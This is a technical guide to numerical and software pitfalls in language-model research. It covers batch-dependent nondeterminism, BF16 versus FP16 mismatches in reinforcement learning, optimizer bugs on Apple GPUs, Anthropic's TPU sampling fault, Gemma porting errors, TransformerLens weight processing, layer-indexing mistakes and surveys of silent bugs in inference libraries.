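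Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

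The repair slows generation. In a test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Few people will accept this slowdown for every run, so most published results probably come from software whose output depends on the batch. The effect is largest for long outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all change responses, especially those of reasoning models. In these models, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and change the accuracy.

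Our researcher's measure depends mainly on the first sentence of each reply, so numerical differences are less likely to affect it than a score on long mathematical solutions. But if she generates the original model's answers in large batches and the steered model's answers one at a time, some answers would change even if the steering did nothing, and she could mistake those changes for an effect of steering. To find out how many change, she can run the original model at both batch sizes and count the replies that switch between agreeing and disagreeing.

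### Generating in one engine and training in another

She also trained her model with Transformers but generates its answers with vLLM, and the two can produce different results even at the same batch size. The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program scores them and the trainer makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training code usually uses a fast engine to generate answers and a separate one to compute gradients. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that rounding differences between the two engines are a major cause of training runs that suddenly fail.

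The generating engine and the trainer hold the same weights but compute differently. The generating engine produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once. They also split the work across GPUs differently and use different GPU programs. Their results differ more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes to.

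Two engines can disagree even if both store every result in BF16. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that one engine may round between two operations while the other rounds only after both. Suppose the first operation gives 20.06 and the second adds 0.05. An engine that rounds in between rounds 20.06 to 20, adds 0.05, and rounds back to 20. An engine that rounds once gets 20.11 and stores 20.125.

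The standard training formula assumes that the answers come from the trainer's own version of the model, with probabilities $\pi$. They actually come from the generating engine's version, with probabilities $\mu$. To correct the gradient exactly, the trainer would have to weight each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \exp\left(\sum_t \left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right),$$

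so small gaps at individual tokens add up over the answer. *Relax* (2026), a description of a training system, gives the size of the gap for Qwen3-4B when SGLang generates and Megatron, NVIDIA's training library, trains. The two engines' log-probabilities differed by 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. A gap of 0.0122 is about a 1% difference in a token's probability. If the gaps have random signs, they would add up to roughly $0.0122 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 0.8$ over an answer of 4,000 tokens, which makes the weight wrong by a factor of about 2. With FP16, the factor would be about 1.1.

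The same measurement is useful outside reinforcement learning. Our researcher can generate tokens with vLLM, record their log-probabilities, then pass the same token IDs to Transformers and compare the log-probabilities. An average difference of around 0.01 in BF16 would be in line with the gap in *Relax*, and a much larger one would be a reason to look for a bug.

Qi and colleagues first checked whether the number format changes test scores. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer questions from two mathematics competitions 32 times each in BF16, FP16 and FP32. No format was consistently best. On AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, BF16 scored 22.6%, FP16 20.1% and FP32 22.3%, but with a limit of 32,000 tokens FP16 scored highest and FP32 lowest. BF16 is therefore reasonable for measuring average benchmark scores, even though it changes individual answers.

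To test training algorithms, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics dataset, that the model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy close to 100%. The team ran each method in two independent training frameworks, verl and Oat. In BF16, accuracy with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, then collapsed. Weighting each token by a version of the ratio above raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent the collapse. Weighting whole answers kept training stable and reached 95%, though the model learned more slowly.

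When Qi and colleagues switched both engines to FP16, a basic algorithm reached 99% and scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best stable BF16 method. Training in BF16 while generating in FP32 was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. BF16 training collapsed after about 600 steps with LoRA on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and became unstable after about 150 steps on OctoThinker-3B, while the FP16 runs continued smoothly. A 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model also learned better in FP16.

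In FP16 the algorithms performed almost identically. Researchers have mostly compared reinforcement learning algorithms in BF16, so a method that wins such a comparison may do so only because it is less sensitive to a numerical mismatch. Qi and colleagues also had to fix a bug unrelated to rounding in verl's version of GRPO, their baseline, before they could test it.

Later tests more strongly support the claim that FP16 reduces the discrepancy between vLLM and the trainer than the claim that it improves training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that FP16 greatly reduced the discrepancy, and training improved across models and algorithms. But those gains came from FP16 combined with a separate fix to the mixed-precision code, so FP16 may explain only part of them. In the *Relax* test, the FP16 run began to earn positive rewards after about 15 steps and the BF16 run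 after about 30, but their final rewards differed by less than 0.03. *Beyond Precision* (2026) directly contradicts Qi and colleagues. Its FP16 run collapsed much as BF16 runs had, and a learning-rate schedule triggered by answer length stabilized it.

FP16 reliably narrows the numerical gap, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Thinking Machines tested more cleanly whether the gap itself does harm. It made the generating and training engines match bit for bit and trained a Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems. That run was smooth, while an otherwise similar run with mismatched engines collapsed around step 318. A third run, with mismatched engines and a weighting correction, was also smooth. With one run of each kind, these results only suggest that the mismatch can cause a collapse and that a change to the algorithm can compensate for it. Qi and colleagues' claim that precision is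 the root cause is therefore too strong.

At the start of some runs, Qi and colleagues saw tokens to which one engine gave a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Ordinary rounding would rarely move a probability that far in a single step, so a difference in the engines' code is worth ruling out. The gap between the engines' probabilities also grew before every collapse, so it is useful to log.

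Rounding can also discard weight updates during training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) raises this problem for reinforcement learning. Near 0.05, adjacent BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per update, so a weight near 0.05 needs more than 100 updates in the same direction to reach the next BF16 value. If the trainer keeps FP32 weights and sends BF16 copies to the generating engine, the engine keeps using many of the old weights.

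The same rounding affects our researcher's fine-tuning if she stores the weights being trained only in BF16. Updates that are too small relative to a weight round away and never accumulate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, weights near 0.05 would stay fixed, while weights near 0.001, where BF16 values are about 0.000008 apart, would move. The loss would still fall, with no sign that much of the model was frozen. Keeping an FP32 copy of the trainable weights prevents this, and with LoRA the copy takes little memory because the adapter is small.

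### A frozen encoder on Apple GPUs

A fault in the code for a particular chip can also freeze weights. In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Simon (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder on her MacBook and seeing the loss stop improving far too early. She had trained the same design many times with better results, so she assumed she had made a mistake. Changing the learning rate, the size of the hidden layer and other settings didn't help.

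She then compared the weights before and after a few training steps. The decoder's weights had changed, but the encoder's were identical to the last decimal place, even though the encoder had large gradients. When she replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the encoder trained normally. Adam's record of squared gradients, the $v_t$ in the formula above, was zero for the whole encoder, which is impossible with nonzero gradients.

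Simon suspected that squaring the large gradients had exceeded the limits of 32-bit numbers, and when she switched to 64-bit numbers the encoder began to train. But because Apple's GPUs don't support 64-bit numbers, she had also moved the computation to the CPU. The encoder trained just as well with 32-bit numbers on the CPU, and the fault turned out to be in PyTorch's code for Apple GPUs.

The encoder differed from the decoder in its memory layout. PyTorch stores a matrix as one long list of numbers, with instructions for finding each row and column. To transpose the matrix, it changes only the instructions, so numbers from the same row are no longer next to each other in the list, a layout called non-contiguous. Simon had initialized the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, a common choice for sparse autoencoders. The copy kept the non-contiguous layout, and Adam's records for the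 encoder had it too.

At the time, Apple's GPU software couldn't work directly on a non-contiguous matrix, so PyTorch made a temporary contiguous copy. That is enough when the GPU only reads the matrix, but when the GPU changes it, PyTorch has to copy the result back to the original. Two operations that Adam uses, `addcmul_` and `addcdiv_`, lacked this last step, so PyTorch discarded the correct results that the GPU had computed.

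The two failures masked each other. `addcmul_` should have updated the squared gradients. If only that operation had failed, Adam would have divided by almost zero and changed the weights by around $10^{10}$, which Simon would have noticed at once. But `addcdiv_`, which applies the change to the weights, also failed, so those weights stayed the same. The decoder kept learning, and the run looked like one with badly chosen settings. In a paper, the result would have seemed to show that sparse autoencoders work poorly on that kind of data.

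Simon was using PyTorch 2.2.1. Version 2.4 had already fixed both operations, and macOS 15 handles non-contiguous matrices without the temporary copy. While testing her fix, she found the same fault in PyTorch's operations for filling a matrix with random numbers, where it still affected older versions of macOS, and she submitted a repair. She suspects that other operations have it too, since each one needs its own code to copy the result back. The quickest protection is to call `.contiguous()` on every weight matrix before creating the optimizer. To catch both this fault and the BF16 problem above, researchers can save the weights, run one optimizer step and count the weights in each trainable matrix that have a non-zero gradient but haven't changed. The Apple fault freezes every weight in a matrix, whereas BF16 rounding may freeze only the larger ones. Comparing an ordinary step on a CPU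 with the same step on the GPU then shows whether the chip-specific code is at fault.

### A missing top token in production

Users of a commercial model can't run such checks because they don't control the software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault began with a precision problem on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

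In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when it should have picked it. The model computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's processor works natively in FP32. To save time, XLA, the compiler for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 and left others in BF16. These operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable. Suppose one operation records the highest probability as 0.501 in FP32, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. In BF16 the same token's probability rounds to 0.5, so the software discards it. The conversion was a documented default of the compiler, so the bug was a precision mismatch and not a defect in XLA.

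Anthropic first added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that selects tokens and deleted the workaround, believing that the rewrite had removed the cause. Deleting the workaround exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The error came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

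Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the same bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem there. It then switched to the exact method and moved some other operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

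Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the fault, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An average score over many questions is a weak test for occasional errors. A study that used Haiku 3.5 as a subject or a grader through Anthropic's own service in those ten days may contain affected answers. Because the model's name would have been the same before, during and after the fault, researchers who use a commercial model should save the date of every request.

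### When to use FP32

FP32 takes twice the memory of the 16-bit formats, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 28 GB instead of 14, before counting activations. The threefold slowdown that Qi and colleagues measured applies to one setup, but a similar slowdown would matter to anyone who needs thousands of long answers. For that work, BF16 is usually good enough, as long as the researcher compares conditions at the same batch size and on the same kind of GPU.

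FP32 is worth the extra time when the conclusion depends on small differences in a model's logits or activations. For our researcher, this includes collecting the activations for her steering vector, measuring how much a single attention head contributes, and comparing two implementations, where BF16 rounding could hide a small bug. These experiments usually need only a few hundred short prompts, so FP32 adds little time. It still helps when a model's developer published only BF16 weights, because it represents those weights exactly and rounds the intermediate results much less.

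If there isn't enough memory to run the whole experiment in FP32, the researcher can run 50 of her prompts in both FP32 and BF16, on a CPU if necessary. If the steering vector points in nearly the same direction in both formats and the same attention heads rank highest, she can run the rest in BF16 and report the comparison. If the ranking changes, the BF16 results can't support a claim about individual heads, however many prompts she runs.

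## Checking that the library computes the original model

Our researcher could run every step in FP32 and still study a slightly different model from the one its developer trained. Companies that release open models publish the weights and often some code, but most people run the weights through Transformers, vLLM or TransformerLens. The programmers of those libraries rewrote the model's calculations to fit their own software. Such a rewrite, called a port, requires many small choices that the weights don't determine, such as which version of an activation function to use or what constant to add before a division. A model can still write fluent text when its port gets one of these choices wrong.

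### The Gemma errors

Google released the first Gemma models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. huggingworld's *v4.38.0* (2024), a copy of the Transformers version tags, dates the first Transformers release with Gemma to 21 February. In the 7B model, 16 attention heads each produce 256 numbers per token, 4,096 in total, but the plain version of the attention code in that release tried to arrange them in rows of 3,072, the size of the residual stream, which made PyTorch stop with an error. Hugging Face fixed this in its first patch, version 4.38.1, but the remaining faults raised no errors.

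Unsloth investigated Gemma because its training losses didn't match what people expected from Google's results. Daniel Han compared five implementations of the model, and Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), dated 6 March, lists eight problems. Two of them concern the prompt. It needs a BOS token, and a typo in Google's technical report attached the word "model" to the end-of-turn marker. Unsloth found the typo by giving the model a knock-knock joke in several formats. The model produced "Gemma who?" with the correct format and "Gemma what?" with the one in the report. A joke is weak evidence, but it shows how a user can test a format when the documentation may be wrong.

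The best-known error concerned the activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's weighted input into its output. Gemma uses one called GELU. Its exact form is

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. There is also an approximation:

$$\text{GELU}(x) \approx \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\left(x + 0.044715\,x^3\right)\right]\right).$$

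Google trained Gemma with the approximate form of GELU, but nearly every implementation outside JAX, Google's numerical library, used the exact form. This is probably because JAX's `gelu` computes the approximation by default, while the PyTorch function of the same name computes the exact form. The exact form is the wrong function for weights trained with the approximation, as Han (2024) points out in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, even though programmers usually treat the more accurate formula as safer.

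Han called this a major issue but published no separate measurement of its effect. The effect was probably small, because the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.0002 for the same input. At $x = 1.4$, for example, the exact form gives 1.2869 and the approximation 1.2867. Adjacent BF16 values are 0.008 apart in that range, so rounding would usually hide the difference, but a careful FP32 comparison would show it.

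The embedding multiplier is another case where the less accurate number may be the right one. Gemma multiplies each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token on entry to the model, by the square root of the residual stream's size, which is $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4256$ for the 7B model. Google's code converts the multiplier to the format of the embeddings, and BF16 rounds it to 55.5. If Google trained the model in BF16, the weights adapted to 55.5, and a port that uses 55.4256 makes every embedding 0.13% too small. The error is only about 0.01% in the 2B model, where 45.2548 becomes 45.25. Code that follows the model's format, as Google's does, switches from 55.5 to 55.4256 when a researcher loads the 7B model in FP32, so FP32 isn't always closer to the conditions of training.

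Gemma's normalization layers had a rounding problem of their own. They divide each activation by its root mean square, then multiply each coordinate by a trained factor. Gemma stores that factor as its distance from 1:

$$y_i = (1 + w_i)\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. If the code adds $1 + w_i$ in BF16, a trained value of 0.003 is lost because the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the sum rounds to 1. Unsloth fixed this by doing the whole calculation in FP32 and converting only the result. Llama's code converts to the lower precision before it multiplies by the weights, so adapting it for Gemma would have introduced the error.

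The most damaging error was probably in the position encoding. The Keras version of Gemma stored token positions in BF16, which rounded positions 8,190 and 8,191 to 8,192, whereas Google's own code used integers. Unsloth found the same fault in Transformers, where it affected both Gemma and Llama and rounded positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 to 8,192. Unsloth also found that multiplying by a rounded reciprocal gave less accurate rotation angles than a single division.

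Transformers 4.38.2, which was out by 6 March, computes rotary encoding in FP32 for both model families. Hugging Face's *Release v4.39.0* credits the change to danielhanchen, Han's account name. The fix for the activation function was still an open proposal on 6 March. Soon afterwards, Han wrote on Reddit that the fixes should already be in the development version of Transformers. His post is copied in the forum thread *Dont download, google scuttled this model*.

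According to that post, the changes together reduced the error, measured as the norm of a difference, from about 10,000 to about 100, and they mattered mainly for long texts. Han gives no benchmark scores, so the post doesn't show how much the errors affected accuracy. In the same thread Surya, a member of the Gemma team, confirmed the findings and blamed inconsistencies between the JAX, PyTorch, Flax and Keras versions. Surya said these mainly hurt fine-tuning and most didn't affect people who only generated text.

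That is plausible for short prompts but less convincing for long ones, because a model that can't distinguish neighbouring positions has that problem at inference as well as in training. A study that ran Gemma in BF16 on documents of several thousand tokens, with version 4.38.0 or 4.38.1, would be worth rerunning.

For historical reasons, Gemma's configuration file still named the exact form of the activation function, which was the wrong one. Later versions of Transformers ignore that setting, use the approximation and print a warning that explains how to override this choice. In *Update config.json*, a user mistook the warning for an error and proposed changing the file so that the model would use the exact form. If the maintainers had accepted the change, everyone who downloaded the file afterwards would have had the bug again. A reply explained that Google had trained the model with the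 approximation and gave the setting that removes the warning. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now lists the approximation as Gemma's default.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

Interpretability libraries add another layer of code between the researcher and the original model. TransformerLens originally loaded models through HookedTransformer, which converted each model's weights to fit the library's own single transformer implementation. Researchers could run the same script on GPT-2 or Llama. But every new architecture needed a new port, and the library's maintainers now call any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs".

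HookedTransformer's default changes to the weights preserve a model's predictions only if the model meets certain conditions.

Folding LayerNorm is the safest step. LayerNorm takes an activation $x$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a trained scale $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each coordinate. If $n = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ and the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, the result is

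$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n + \big(W\beta + b\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The loader stores the two brackets as the layer's new weights and bias, and discards $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The output is the same for any input, apart from rounding. The activation recorded immediately after LayerNorm is different, because the scale and bias are now inside the next layer.

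Centering the writing weights changes the residual stream. The loader subtracts the mean across coordinates from whatever each attention or feed-forward layer adds to the stream, so an addition of (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so in models that use it the change doesn't affect any later layer. Llama, Gemma and most other recent open models use RMSNorm, described above for Gemma, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm divides (3, 1, 2) by 2.16 and (1, −1, 0) by 0.82 and gets different results, so centering would change these models' predictions.

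Centering the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, lowers every logit at a given position by the same amount $c$. The probabilities don't change:

$$\frac{e^{z_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes folding as mathematically equivalent but warns that the logits won't match those from Hugging Face. The mismatch comes from centering the unembedding, which shifts the logits, while folding preserves them up to rounding. Raw logits can therefore differ greatly after processing even if nothing is wrong, so researchers should compare log-probabilities instead. Centering does change the probabilities in a model such as Gemma 2, which passes its logits through a nonlinear function before computing probabilities, so a loader must skip the step for that model.

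The loader also folds value biases. In some models, such as GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector to the values it averages. The attention weights sum to 1, so this constant always contributes the same amount to the head's output, and the loader can move that contribution to the bias of the whole attention layer. The layer's total output stays the same, but each head's share changes. If a researcher measures a head's importance by setting its output to zero, she removes the constant with the original weights but not with the processed ones. She can therefore get different rankings of the same heads from the two loaders, even though neither has a bug.

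In practice rounding also matters, most of all in mixture-of-experts models. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes a half-precision test of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral AI. The errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the ordinary version of the model. For such models, TransformerLens recommends skipping the processing or using a more precise format.

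These steps are useful for some analyses, such as direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from each head and layer. This is possible because they all add to the residual stream. With the original unembedding, a head that raised every logit by 5 would seem important although it had no effect on the probabilities. Centering the unembedding removes that contribution. TransformerLens recommends processed weights for this kind of analysis and for studying the norm of the residual stream, and unprocessed weights for generating text or matching Hugging Face.

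### The redesign

On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a replacement for HookedTransformer that runs the Hugging Face model itself and attaches hooks to it. For each architecture, an adapter records which part of the Hugging Face code corresponds to which hook. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and TransformerBridge started with 48 architectures. HookedTransformer will keep working throughout version 3, and Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

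The new loader applies the old weight processing only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to the migration guide, the old hook names still work, so a researcher who moves an old notebook to the new loader and forgets this call may get different head attributions without an error. The page on compatibility mode, however, says the old names exist only after the call. Researchers can avoid depending on either account by calling the function explicitly, or by deliberately leaving it out and recording that choice in the paper. The function changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and TransformerLens warns against calling it twice.

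The new design removes one port from the chain, but TransformerLens inherits any errors in the Transformers port. Larson's team checks each adapter by comparing its output with that of the underlying Hugging Face model. The Gemma adapter would pass this check even if Transformers still ran the model with the exact GELU, so agreement between the two libraries is weak evidence that either one matches Google's code.

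### Settings that a port can lose

An adapter also has to pass on the right settings. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, written for people who build adapters, lists the recurring mistakes in order of frequency. Transformers stores each model's settings in a configuration file, but the names vary. For example, the small constant $\epsilon$ in the normalization formula is called `variance_epsilon` in Llama's normalization code and `eps` in most others. Code that looks up the wrong name may use a default value without raising an error.

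A wrong position setting comes first on the list. Rotary encoding divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates pair $k$ by an angle of

$$\theta_k = B^{-2k/d}$$

per token, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $B$ is a constant called the base. Suppose a developer trained a model with a base of 1,000,000 and the port uses 10,000. In a head with 64 numbers per vector, the pair with $k = 16$ should turn by 0.001 radians per token but turns by 0.01. Between tokens 100 positions apart, the angle is 1 radian instead of 0.1.

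Query and key vectors recorded before the rotation look almost right, but the attention pattern and everything computed from it are wrong. The error grows with the distance between tokens, so a head that should attend to a name early in a document may appear to attend to nearby words instead. A single-token prompt can't reveal the error because its only token always gets all the attention.

Missing softcaps are a problem in Gemma 2. A softcap keeps a number $z$ between $-c$ and $c$ by replacing it with

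$$c\,\tanh(z/c).$$

Gemma 2 applies a soft cap, $c\tanh(x/c)$, to the attention scores with $c = 50$ and to the final logits with $c = 30$. The cap reduces attention scores of 90 and 80 to about 47.3 and 46.1, so the first token gets about 3.5 times as much attention as the second. If a library omits the cap, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. The head would then seem to attend to a single token, and a researcher might describe it as a precise lookup mechanism.

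Transformers itself had this fault. Gemma 2's plain attention code lacked the attention softcap until Hugging Face restored it in version 4.42.3. The release notes attribute the omission to a maintainer's mistake and describe the cap as essential, mostly for the 27B model. Unsloth found that turning it off in the 9B model had only a modest effect on the loss. A researcher who tests a port on the smaller model because it fits on her GPU could therefore miss an error that seriously damages the larger one. Faster attention code can also leave out the cap, so Unsloth ruled out Flash Attention, a popular fast version, for Gemma 2.

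The cap on the final logits is easier to overlook. It changes the differences between logits but never their order, so greedy decoding gives the same text from the same prompt with or without it, and many benchmark scores don't move. If the uncapped logits for "No" and "Yes" are 24 and 20, the capped values are about 19.9 and 17.5. The odds of "No" over "Yes" are then about 11 to 1 in the correct model and 55 to 1 in the faulty port. TransformerLens describes the symptom as logits that look flat or saturated at the extremes, but the formula predicts the opposite, with the largest logits too far apart.

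A port can get two normalization constants wrong. The wrong $\epsilon$ hardly matters for large activations but can matter for small ones. If an activation's mean square is 0.0001, changing $\epsilon$ from 0.000001 to 0.00001 shrinks the normalized activation by about 4%. The other constant is the 1 in Gemma's $1 + w_i$. A port that omits it multiplies a coordinate with a stored weight of 0.1 by 0.1 instead of 1.1.

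Forgetting to scale the embeddings makes them about 55 times too small in Gemma 7B. This barely affects the first attention layer's output, because the normalization before that layer removes the overall size. But the layer then adds its normal-sized output to the tiny embedding, so the residual stream contains little information about the token itself from then on. A researcher might conclude that Gemma overwrites its input words in the first layer. The Hugging Face code for Gemma already scales the embeddings, so TransformerLens warns adapter writers not to scale them again, because that would multiply them by 3,072 in total.

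The list also includes dividing the attention heads into the wrong groups and treating a gated feed-forward layer, in which one set of neurons controls another, as an ordinary one. Han reported that a setting for Microsoft's Phi-3 made the sliding attention window 2,047 tokens long instead of 2,048. This error would show up only when the text is longer than the window.

### Which layer a hidden state belongs to

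A researcher can record correct activations from a correct port and still label them with the wrong layer. The Transformers library can return the residual stream at every layer as a list called `hidden_states`. Entry 0 holds the embeddings, so the list has one more entry than the model has blocks, where a block is an attention layer with its feed-forward layer. TransformerLens and the model code number the blocks from 0, so entry 14 is the output of block 13. For a model with 32 blocks, the entries correspond to TransformerLens's hook names as follows.

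| Entry in `hidden_states` | What it contains | TransformerLens hook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Embeddings | `embed.hook_out` |
| 1 | Output of block 0 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` |
| 14 | Output of block 13 | `blocks.13.hook_resid_post` |
| 31 | Output of block 30 | `blocks.30.hook_resid_post` |
| 32 | Output of block 31 after the final normalization | `ln_final.hook_out` |

Suppose our researcher computes steering vectors from every entry and finds that entry 14 separates the two groups of prompts best. She then attaches a hook to the output of block 14 and subtracts the vector there, one block too late. The residual stream usually changes gradually from block to block, so the vector will probably still have some effect, and she will have no reason to suspect a mistake. She may report a weak effect and conclude that the direction explains only part of the model's tendency to agree. "Layer 14"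 may also refer to different activations in two papers, if the count starts at the embeddings in one and at the first block in the other.

In the Transformers code for GPT-2, Llama and most similar models, the model applies the final normalization to the last entry before storing it, but not to the other entries, so the list doesn't include the last block's raw output. TransformerLens's guide to matching the two libraries maps every entry to a block's raw output and doesn't mention this exception, so someone following it could report an error in a correct port.

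In a plot of activation norms by layer, the switch can look like a sudden change in the model's behaviour at the last block. It also affects the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into logits by applying the final normalization and then the unembedding, to see what the model would predict at that point. If a researcher does this to every entry, she normalizes the last one twice, and her lens disagrees with the model's real output at the one layer where it should match exactly. She can test for this by multiplying the last entry by the unembedding without normalizing it. If the result matches the model's logits, allowing for a final softcap if there is one, the entry is already normalized.

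### A correction from OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers used the wrong activation function for one of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes a study in which GPT-4 explained individual neurons in the smaller model GPT-2. GPT-4 received pieces of text with a neuron's activation at each token and proposed what the neuron responds to. It then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They published the activations and explanations for GPT-2 XL in May and for GPT-2 small in July.

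On 30 August they added a correction to the project's front page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They had run the GPT-2 models with an "optimized" GELU instead of the original one. The model's behaviour was very similar, but the neuron activations used for the explanations were wrong. For GPT-2 small, the error was 0.0090 at the median, 0.0252 at the 90th percentile, 0.0839 at the 99th and 0.1736 at the 99.9th.

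These errors are much larger than the gap between the exact GELU and the approximation in Gemma, which is at most about 0.0002 for a single input. The correction doesn't identify the optimized function, but a coarser approximation would better explain the errors. A common one, $x$ multiplied by a sigmoid of $1.702x$, is off by up to 0.02, and errors from earlier layers could add up to the larger values.

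Whether an error of 0.009 matters depends on the neuron. GELU never goes below about −0.17, and neurons that aren't responding to a token mostly have values between that and zero, so the error is noticeable for them. The error is negligible for a neuron that reaches 5 on the words it responds to, and GPT-4 would probably have written the same explanation. The scores on random text, where most neurons aren't responding, are more likely to have changed. OpenAI gave error figures only for GPT-2 small. The paper's main subject, GPT-2 XL, has four times as many layers in which errors could build up.

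The correction shows that the published activations were wrong, but it doesn't include new explanations or scores, so it doesn't show whether any finding changed. It is hard to find another published interpretability result that its authors corrected after discovering a fault in a port, and harder to find one whose conclusion changed. Such faults may rarely change conclusions, but it is equally possible that few people rerun old analyses after a library changes. Anyone who relied on particular neurons from the GPT-2 small data can check them on a laptop by running the model with its original activation function, because the model has only 124 million parameters.

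## Testing for silent bugs and tracing them to a cause

Most of the checks so far are for known faults, but our researcher may also run into one that nobody has reported. She can't test every part of every library, so it helps to know where bugs have turned up before. Several studies have counted them in bug trackers, the public pages where users report faults and developers record repairs.

### Where users find bugs

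Jiang and colleagues reviewed the changes developers made to Transformers and vLLM in 2024 and kept the 313 that fixed a bug, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM. Just over half of the bugs crashed the program. In 37% of the Transformers cases and 43% of the vLLM cases, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result. In 46 of these 120 cases, a developer had implemented an algorithm incorrectly, and in 40 the code called another function incorrectly, for example with a wrong argument.

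The developers had written 7,748 tests for the two libraries, but only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs made a test fail when they entered the code. To find out why, the team reran the tests on 139 of the bugs. For 32% of these, no test ran the faulty function. For another 42%, tests ran the function but never with the input or setting that triggered the bug. For the remaining 26%, a test ran the faulty lines and passed anyway.

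Tests of Idefics2, a model that reads images and text, ran only with the cache of earlier attention results switched off, so they missed bugs that appeared when it was on. A test of the translation model MBart checked that a resized embedding table had the right shape, but missed that the table no longer scaled its embeddings. Jiang and colleagues found that tests often try only one combination of settings for a function that has dozens. A researcher should therefore be most suspicious of the settings in her script that differ from the defaults, particularly if she uses several together.

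*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 resolved bugs from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, unexpected output 13% and "silent errors" 1%. The 1% figure understates the share of silent bugs because it covers only hidden defects, such as a conversion tool that writes a broken model file without a warning. Most of the bugs with unexpected output were also silent, since the engine kept running and reported no error.

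In 102 of those cases the engine generated the wrong tokens. The output contained garbled characters in 37 cases, made no sense in 20, had an odd length in 15 and repeated itself in 13. Anyone who read the output could have noticed these 85. The other 17 were inconsistencies that a user finds by comparing two runs.

Gu and colleagues collected only silent errors, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 44%, was a lower benchmark score from text that looked fine. The engine's own logic caused 31% of the errors, model definitions 26%, low-level GPU programs 24% and numerical precision 19%.

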